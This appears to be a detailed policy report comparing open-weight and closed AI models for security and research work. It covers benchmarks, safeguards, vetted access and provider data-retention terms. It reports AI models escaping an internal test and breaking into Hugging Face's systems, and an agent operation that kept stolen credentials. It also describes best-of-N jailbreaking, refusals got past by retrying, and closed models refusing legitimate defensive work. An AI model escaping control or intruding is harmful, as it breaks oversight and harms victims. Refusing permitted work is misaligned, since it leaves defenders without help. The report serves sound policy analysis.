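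Epoch AI's estimate covers the most tests. It uses the Cyber ECI, a security version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch first estimates the difficulty of 34 security benchmarks together with that of the general index's benchmarks, then estimates each model's ability from its security results alone. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry uses this position to derive the headline figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171.

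Much of the apparent increase in the lag, from AISI's four to seven months to Epoch's six to seven, comes from how the two organisations count. AISI measured from one release date to another. Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Z.ai had said it would publish the weights two weeks after unveiling the model, so by AISI's method the lag would be about four to six months. By Epoch's method, the lag would have grown to about eight months by early December unless a better open-weight model for security had appeared.

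Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the index's scores depend on only a few tests, and a model needs just two benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI rescales the index to rise at the same pace as the general index, so readers cannot use it to tell whether security skills are improving faster than others. The index also leans towards attack skills. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in the index when Epoch first built it in June measured how well a model constructs exploits. Someone who investigates break-ins can learn more from AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, though AISI has not published a separate lag for them.

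The two newest leaders, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, don't seem to have had a comparable public test. Relying on their general scores instead would be risky, especially for K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot says it reduced that model's hacking skills. The best open-weight model on a general index may therefore be worse at security work than GLM-5.3, or even than the older K3.

### Biology and chemistry

Neither institute appears to have published a lag for biology or chemistry, and AISI tells readers not to extend its security results to other fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest, with two sets of science questions. On FrontierScience, which consists of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 79.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 79.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences between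 GLM-5.2 and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, all the models scored above 90%, so the test does little to distinguish them.

These scores are based on exam questions, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would help a chemist plan a synthesis or a biologist work with unpublished sequences. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, CAISI graded only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct, so the results are evidence about access rather than ability.

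### What an ordinary customer gets

A test of a model's full ability can overstate what a customer receives. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into a model, from system-level safeguards, such as filters the developer runs around it. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it tested the closed models without system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. The evaluation of Kimi K3 used the same arrangement.

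| Test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Setting not stated | As released; few refusals |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, ability | System-level safeguards off, trained refusals on | As downloaded |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, safeguards | All safeguards on, as for the public | As downloaded |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | System-level safeguards off | Safeguards on; they blocked nothing |
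| Irregular on GLM-5.3 (Pogorelec) | Not part of the published comparison | As released; no refusals |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | Many benchmarks, so settings may vary | Many benchmarks, so settings may vary |

The American scores in the Kimi K3 comparison are therefore an upper limit for most customers. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a closed model scores S without filters, the filters catch a share f of the tasks, and the fallback model scores B on those, the customer gets

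delivered score = (1 − f) × S + f × B

If the service refuses outright, B is zero. The leading American models averaged 76% on ExploitBench and K3 scored 32%, so K3 would be the better tool once the filters stopped more than 58% of the tasks. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 would be better than Mythos 5 once the filters stopped more than 30%. If the flagged tasks went instead to a model as good as Opus 4.8, which scored 38% in CAISI's test, the closed service would beat K3 however many tasks the filters caught, and the threshold for GLM-5.3 would rise to 59%. These calculations combine results from different testers. They also assume that the filters catch easy and hard tasks equally often and that the fallback model answers.

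No benchmark gives the value of f, and it will vary greatly with the work. Users therefore need to know how often closed services refuse real work like theirs, and whether vetted access changes that.

Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, at 57%, but Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. For a customer without special access, GLM-5.2 was therefore about 20 points behind the best available closed model, rather than 36, even before any filter applied.

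Test results for open-weight models are closer to what users get than those for closed models, at least on security tasks. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented cloud servers without extra filters, much as a well-equipped organisation might. CAISI used a version with fewer bits per weight, after checking on two other benchmarks that this did not noticeably reduce quality. An organisation with weaker hardware, a more compressed copy or a smaller token budget would get worse results than those published.

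Open-weight models also refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI wrote. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building exploits but do not state a harmful aim. Its refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose than on the activity, which suits a defender with an honest reason. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards even easier to get past. Simple techniques worked in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. In AISI's study, V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, which the hospital engineer needs. AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

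## Case reports of blocked work and vetted access

The main evidence on how safeguards affect legitimate users comes from reports by people whose work a closed service blocked. The most detailed report is from the download site Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's engineers then had to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They needed a timeline, a list of affected credentials, and a way to tell real damage from decoy activity.

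Hugging Face's engineers first tried closed models through commercial APIs. To analyse an attack, an engineer has to give the model material such as the intruder's commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. In its later technical report, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

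The engineers switched to a quantized copy of GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually take days with conventional analysis. A closed model might have saved just as much time if it had accepted the log, so the advantage of GLM-5.2 was that it did not refuse. Self-hosting also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an incident. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, went further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He called the episode a clear example of how open models make defence easier, and used it to argue against lobbying to restrict them.

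The case supports Hugging Face's advice better than Ng's broader argument. It shows that safeguards can stop a defender at a critical moment, but not that attackers generally have freer tools. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it suspected either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, but its caution about what the case shows makes its account more credible.

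### Other blocked requests

Ng's own team soon had a similar problem with a much more ordinary task, described in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). The team asked two coding agents to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source program it had written. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible lines of attack, then refused to go further. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running inside OpenWorker. Ng does not report what the review found, so the case provides evidence about access but little about the quality of the open-weight models' work.

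Safeguards can block even a small repair. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to a product under development. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer had also been blocked when checking whether published exploits would work against the company's own services. Claude suggested an older model, which also resisted.

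Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A service that helps to find flaws but refuses to help exploit them can therefore leave professional vulnerability researchers with a long list of unconfirmed flaws.

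InternetUA also reports that some teams have moved to local models after repeated refusals. Crowdfense, a company that deals in exploits, uses closed models mainly for reverse engineering and local systems for finding flaws and building exploits. Its technical director, Paolo Stagno, gave confidentiality as the reason. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might well keep this work in-house even if closed services never blocked it.

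### How services decide

Filters, trained refusals and fallbacks each look different to the user. Graham Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* records that when a filter blocked a request in April, Claude Code returned an error with a link to apply for vetted access and a command for switching to an older model. A trained refusal looks like an ordinary answer, and rewording the request or stating its purpose may help. A fallback produces an answer, but possibly a worse one. For example, when Fable 5 launched in June, it passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

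Services confuse defenders with attackers because they usually have no good evidence of who is asking or who owns the system in question, and a stated purpose is easy to invent. Filters can also react to the topic alone. The security researcher Matt Suiche told TechCrunch in June that a request for secure code was enough to make Fable switch to the weaker model, according to a copy of the article on PoweredByAI. Suiche guessed that the filter worked by keywords, but a trained classifier that was too sensitive to security vocabulary would produce much the same results.

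AppSec Santa (2026) describes a filter of this kind as tuned for recall, the share of harmful requests it catches. The cost is low precision, which is the share of blocked requests that really are harmful. If a fraction p of all requests is malicious, and the filter stops a fraction r of those and a fraction f of the legitimate ones, then

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose that 1% of requests are malicious and that a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Its precision is then 16%, meaning that about five out of six blocked requests are legitimate. The provider could still truthfully report that the filter rarely affects honest users, because 95% of legitimate requests go through.

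Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem for long jobs. If Hugging Face had submitted its log in batches of 50 events, it would have needed about 350 requests. If each request had independently had a 1% chance of being blocked, the chance of processing the whole log without interruption would have been 3%.

Providers have a serious reason to accept false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that doctors rarely poison people, and engineers rarely blow up bridges, partly because the long training that teaches them how also teaches them professional ethics. AI gives the ability to people without the training or the ethics. Safeguards on closed models still deny attackers the best tools, but only until open-weight models catch up. In the July tests, the leading closed models were far better at building exploits than Kimi K3. The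 common objection that criminals simply use models without safeguards, which techtipsy makes forcefully, is therefore only partly right.

### How often it happens

None of these reports gives a rate of blocked requests. Ng describes one review and adds only that several security officers have complained of refusals. Hugging Face's "large part" comes closest to a number. Anthropic warns that even approved users should expect some mistaken blocks, but doesn't publish how many. So a hospital can't tell from these cases whether to expect a block on one request in five or one in five hundred.

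The security group Cisco Talos recommends that organisations monitor their own refusal rates and plan around them. An organisation could usefully test perhaps 100 recent tasks, with confidential data removed, and count trained refusals, filter blocks and fallbacks separately. If 12 of the 100 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 7% and 20%. If none failed, it could still be as high as about 3%. Some tasks should be repeated on different days, because InternetUA reports complaints from security professionals that the same request can get a full answer, a cut-down one or a refusal. A batch of exploit-related prompts may draw attention to the account, so asking the provider first would be sensible.

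The result is the number missing from the earlier comparison of benchmark scores. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would outperform the average leading American model only if the filters blocked more than 58% of the tasks outright. A laboratory that finds 5% of its tasks blocked has little reason to switch for access alone, unless those are the urgent tasks.

### Cryptography

Closed models have helped with some very sensitive cryptography work, where a discovery might one day expose other people's data. But most of the people who did this work had unusual access.

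Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two new attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other applies to a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affects systems now in use.

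Two factoring records followed in September. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers use published challenge numbers to measure how large a key an attacker could break. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as secure as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher. Scientific American at first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts from Cognition's agent, Devin. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) later reported that Lu had used Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor the 896-bit number on 19 September. In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.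 The engineering was demanding, but because the targets were public challenge numbers, there is less reason for a filter to block this work than a request to break a key in use.

Three separate disclosures came within a week around 3 December and are easy to confuse. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude found the results, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One paper describes a new quantum attack on two of these standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. A review panel of cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, which is far too many to be practical.

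In a warning on 2 December, US agencies urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant encryption sooner. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) was among the reports published the next day. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the National Security Agency did not specify the discoveries or the systems they affected. Eight companies supported the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which mentions no AI model or discovery.

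ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice attack. The two companies found them separately and have not named the unreleased models involved.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Model or agent | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic researchers |
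| 3 September | RSA-260 factored | Devin | Eric Lu, Cognition |
| 19 September | RSA-896 factored | Claude | Stephen Weis, Anthropic |
| 30 November | Impractical quantum attack on lattice standards; three supporting results | Internal research version of Claude | Anthropic |
| 5 December | Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption mathematics | Unreleased models | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Everyone in the last column works for an AI company, and at least three of the five results came from models that the public could not use. The table shows what closed models can do in cryptography, but not what a university cryptographer with an ordinary account would be allowed to do. Access may also get harder, as ABC News reports that both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

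### Vetted access

Both companies respond to the complaints by checking who the user is and then loosening the safeguards. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whose analysis of a worm Claude had blocked. After Anthropic reviewed the researcher's identity, published work and purpose, the researcher could do the same kind of analysis. The filter is fast and uses few resources, but it lacks the context that such a review provides.

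In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, while OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and offered users in the highest tier a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). PoweredByAI reports that by June Anthropic had opened Mythos to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries.

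The contrast has since partly reversed. Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program in October and now offers Mythos models even to individuals who pass an identity check and do defensive work. Project Glasswing's members are moving to the program's highest tier. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue users get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

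| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Newest general models with looser safeguards | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None given |
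| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | As above | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | As above | None |

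Red also gives organisations access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and some can get GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval. For an independent researcher, however, the fair comparison with an open-weight model may be GPT-6 Sol or Mythos 5.2 rather than GPT-6.2 Astra. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the public frontier on benchmarks do not account for this.

The hospital engineer from the first section would probably qualify for Defense Access, since it covers malware analysis. An administrator would have to apply for the hospital, give its registration details, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. On most business products, an administrator must also turn on the access after approval. OpenAI's looser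 safeguards are also off by default, so an approved user who doesn't turn them on will still get standard refusals.

An individual applying to Anthropic's vetted access programme needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says the verification company Persona holds both. techtipsy objects to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission to protect one's own service. The programme also requires Anthropic to retain data unless the organisation already has an exemption, which matters to anyone with confidential files.

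Approval can take only a few days, as it did for Graham Helton, who applied in April. The target for a decision has changed from two business days in Anthropic's earlier terms to seven in early October and now two days for Defense Access. Even two days is a long time during a break-in, so vetted access is useful for incident response mainly if an organisation obtains it beforehand, much as Hugging Face recommends preparing a local model. Verification might not have unblocked Hugging Face's work with Fable in July, because the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models until October.

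Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for reporting a flaw, or a similar credential. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a redacted report or client reference. These are reasonable ways to identify professionals, but they exclude skilled amateurs and new consultancies. Specialized Access is narrower still, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

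Some organisations may be unable to join, however skilled they are. The early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a more cautious approach to companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also considers whether the laws that apply to an applicant could force the applicant to hand over access. Security firms need separate approval to use Claude on work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids firms from using Daybreak for customers and directs those that want to do so to a partner programme.

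Approved users can still have requests refused. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. It can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Verification also does not protect users from government action, such as the export controls that the United States placed on Mythos and Fable in June (mentioned in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*).

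A virologist whose legitimate question triggers a filter cannot use either programme to get it answered. Anthropic states that verification changes only its cyber safeguards and that its safeguards for research biology apply in every tier, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 might answer the virologist's question, but CAISI's test does not establish whether the answer would be right.

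## Contracts and policies on data sent to hosted models

The provider of a hosted model receives everything in a prompt, including, in the hospital engineer's case, patients' names. It may store the text, scan it for misuse, let an employee read it, or train a later model on it. A court or a thief may also obtain it. These exposures are largely separate. For example, a provider can scan a prompt without keeping it, and a promise not to train on prompts does not stop a judge from demanding them. Courts and thieves can mostly obtain only text that the provider still stores.

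### Consumer, business and API accounts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give organisations better terms than they give consumers, especially on training. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer has opted in. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. The table describes each company's terms as of the date shown.

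| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Trains on chats if the user agrees, and then keeps them for up to five years (2025) | Trains on chats unless the user opts out (2025) | May train on chats and have people read some of them, which it keeps for up to three years (2025) |
| Business | No training without permission (September 2026) | No training unless the customer opts in (August 2026) | No training without permission (2025) |
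| API | Stores text for 30 days, or not at all for approved customers, except with its most capable models (November 2026) | Stores text for up to 30 days, or not at all for approved customers (November 2026) | Paid: no training, storage for a limited time. Free: training and human review (2025) |

Researchers can easily expose unpublished work by using the free tier of Google's API. Under the 2025 terms, Google's reviewers could read an unpublished idea that a university group in Boston tried out there, but a group in Frankfurt got the paid terms even without paying. Consumer accounts with any of the three companies are poorly suited to sensitive work. OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU allows it to monitor any content users submit, in order to prevent misuse. Zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering, has never applied to consumer ChatGPT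 plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Zero data retention also covers ordinary requests but not every feature. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep log text that an engineer pastes into a request, but it keeps a log uploaded through the Files interface until someone deletes it. OpenAI treats batch jobs the same way as uploaded files, and Anthropic also excludes its batch and file interfaces. Anthropic makes further exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests.

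Customers choose the location separately. OpenAI can store and process data in the United States, a European region and the United Arab Emirates. In seven other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it offers only local storage and may process the text elsewhere. A clinic in Frankfurt could keep its patients' letters in the European region if it used an eligible model, which it could not do with Ergo on Bedrock. A clinic in London could not keep the processing in Britain. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on its newer models, and outside the United States it must first approve the customer for reduced retention or monitoring. Account details and usage statistics may still leave the region.

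### Anthropic's Covered Models

Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models. Since 9 June 2026, it has by default kept all prompts to these models, and their answers, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos, with the latest added on 9 November. The rule applies on every cloud platform, and an organisation cannot use zero data retention in any workspace or cloud subscription that has access to a Covered Model. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

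Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so approved customers can still use it without data storage. For security work, they may lose little capability by choosing it over the listed models, since it shared the lead on Epoch AI's security index in October.

Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

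P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request separately cannot detect the series.

However, this example supports storing text less strongly than it first appears to. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, and several hundred blocked requests from one account would stand out in those results. The case for storing text is stronger when each step of an attack looks harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against about 50 organisations, drawn from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Connecting such steps requires keeping at least part of the text.

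Software scans the stored text by default. Only a small group of approved Anthropic staff can read it, and only through a controlled process, for example after the software has flagged something. A log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

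These exceptions matter more to security teams than to most customers because safeguards readily flag incident responders' prompts, as Hugging Face found. Anthropic employees are therefore more likely to read a responder's material, and the company is more likely to keep it for longer than 30 days.

Cloud platforms enforce the rule by blocking requests. On Amazon's Bedrock, each model works only with certain retention modes. A customer sets the mode for the whole account or for a single project, and the project's setting takes precedence. According to AWS's *Data retention*, written when Fable 5 was new, Fable worked only with a mode that allowed Amazon to share the text with the developer. A project with any other setting got an error. The hospital could open one project for Fable and keep zero data retention everywhere else, and an administrator could prevent staff from changing the setting.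 If Anthropic's filter declined a request and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, Opus's rules applied to that answer, and Anthropic did not receive it.

On Anthropic's own platform, an administrator turns on data retention for a separate workspace and accepts additional terms, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. The change applies only to later requests. Microsoft's customers need a separate Azure subscription.

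Amazon and Anthropic give different accounts of who holds prompts and answers. According to Amazon's documentation, Amazon shares them with Anthropic, which keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic's more recent help page says the stored data stays inside Amazon's cloud. The arrangement may have changed between the two documents, but a hospital that must list everyone who receives patients' data should ask both companies for a current answer in writing.

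### What customers objected to

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the June rule overrode some customers' existing zero-retention contracts, and many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, refused to test the model because Anthropic would have stored its private questions. Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if rivals did not adopt a similar rule.

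According to Anthropic's account of the complaints, a company that adds another firm to the list of those storing its data may have to notify every customer and amend its contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should check alerts, but wanted their own trained staff to do it.

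### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded on 1 September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. With all its options switched on, the system works in four steps:

1. Prompts and answers go into a storage account that the customer owns, under the customer's encryption keys.
2. Automated software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns such as an attack spread over several sessions or the use of stolen credentials.
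3. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates using the stored text.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. Pogorelec adds that only eligible organisations can use it, and that it works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, but not yet on Microsoft's. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stay within its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer.

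For now, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, though it may withdraw this option at any time. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is misleading because 30-day storage is still the default and Anthropic does not list Mythos among the models covered by the temporary arrangement.

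Storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A hospital that switches on only storage in its own account has not necessarily ruled out human review by Anthropic.

Anthropic has also described the system as giving the same privacy as zero data retention, which is reasonable if privacy means what Anthropic's employees can see. But the customer now holds a rolling archive of prompts and answers, which a litigant can demand and an intruder in the customer's cloud account can steal. Many organisations keep such logs anyway, so for them the added risk may be small.

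### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI took advantage of the complaints. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised approved API customers that they could keep using its most capable models without having their data stored. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

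The consultancy Convective describes how the system works in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI began introducing it in phases on 22 September. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records and sees the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A wrongly suspected customer can choose to show OpenAI the text to appeal.

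OpenAI's API terms allow exceptions to its promise. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. Under Private Retention, it then stores the customer's text in encrypted form and lets no one read it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read exchanges that its classifiers flag. Anthropic's standard rule for Covered Models applies to everyone in advance, whereas OpenAI can impose similar terms on a single customer later, and a malware laboratory might reasonably worry that this would happen to it.

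| Arrangement | Where the stored text is | Whether the developer's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered Models, standard terms | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | In the customer's cloud account | No |
| OpenAI zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's cloud account (flagged and sampled exchanges only) | No |
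| OpenAI Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | With OpenAI (flagged exchanges) | Yes |

Both companies still scan text under all these arrangements. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has a person review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

### The 2025 preservation order

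A court order overrides a provider's promise to delete text. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September. In November 2025, the judge ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the lawsuit.

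Under a 30-day deletion rule, a provider normally holds only the last 30 days of a customer's text. A preservation order stops the deletions, so the archive keeps growing while the order is in force. OpenAI said the preservation order it received did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. A ban on training or human review would not have given them the same protection.

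The newer systems make this less clear, because the text exists but is stored in the customer's account under the customer's keys. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain those logs.

### The Copenhagen dispute

A dispute over unpublished research shows how hard it is to check what happened to a prompt. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought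 it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two obvious routes from the Copenhagen prompts to the discovery. Two groups searching DNA databases for CRISPR-like systems may also find the same one independently.

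No public evidence shows that the prompts played any part. But the Copenhagen researchers cannot check Anthropic's denial, because Anthropic holds the training records and the log of who read which transcripts, which would settle the matter. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this doubt, though its ideas can still leak through colleagues, reviewers or its own servers.

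### Open-weight models on someone else's servers

A customer who rents an open-weight model from a third party faces the same five exposures, but the host sets most of the terms. Moonshot and Zhipu can impose a retention rule like Anthropic's on an independent host only through the model's licence. A customer who dislikes one host's terms can switch to another. On Bedrock, Amazon stores nothing if zero data retention is available for the model and the customer selects it.

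Having more hosts also means more contracts to read. A customer of OpenRouter needs acceptable terms from both OpenRouter and the host that runs the model. Convective recommends getting written terms from every company in the chain. A small host may also have less to spend on security than Google or Amazon, so it may be less able to keep a promise not to store prompts.

The privacy risks of using a Chinese model depend partly on who hosts it. DeepSeek's privacy policy in 2025 provided for storing users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Prompts sent to the same weights on an independent European or American host are not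 exposed to the Chinese law or to that kind of mistake by DeepSeek.

### What an audit could add

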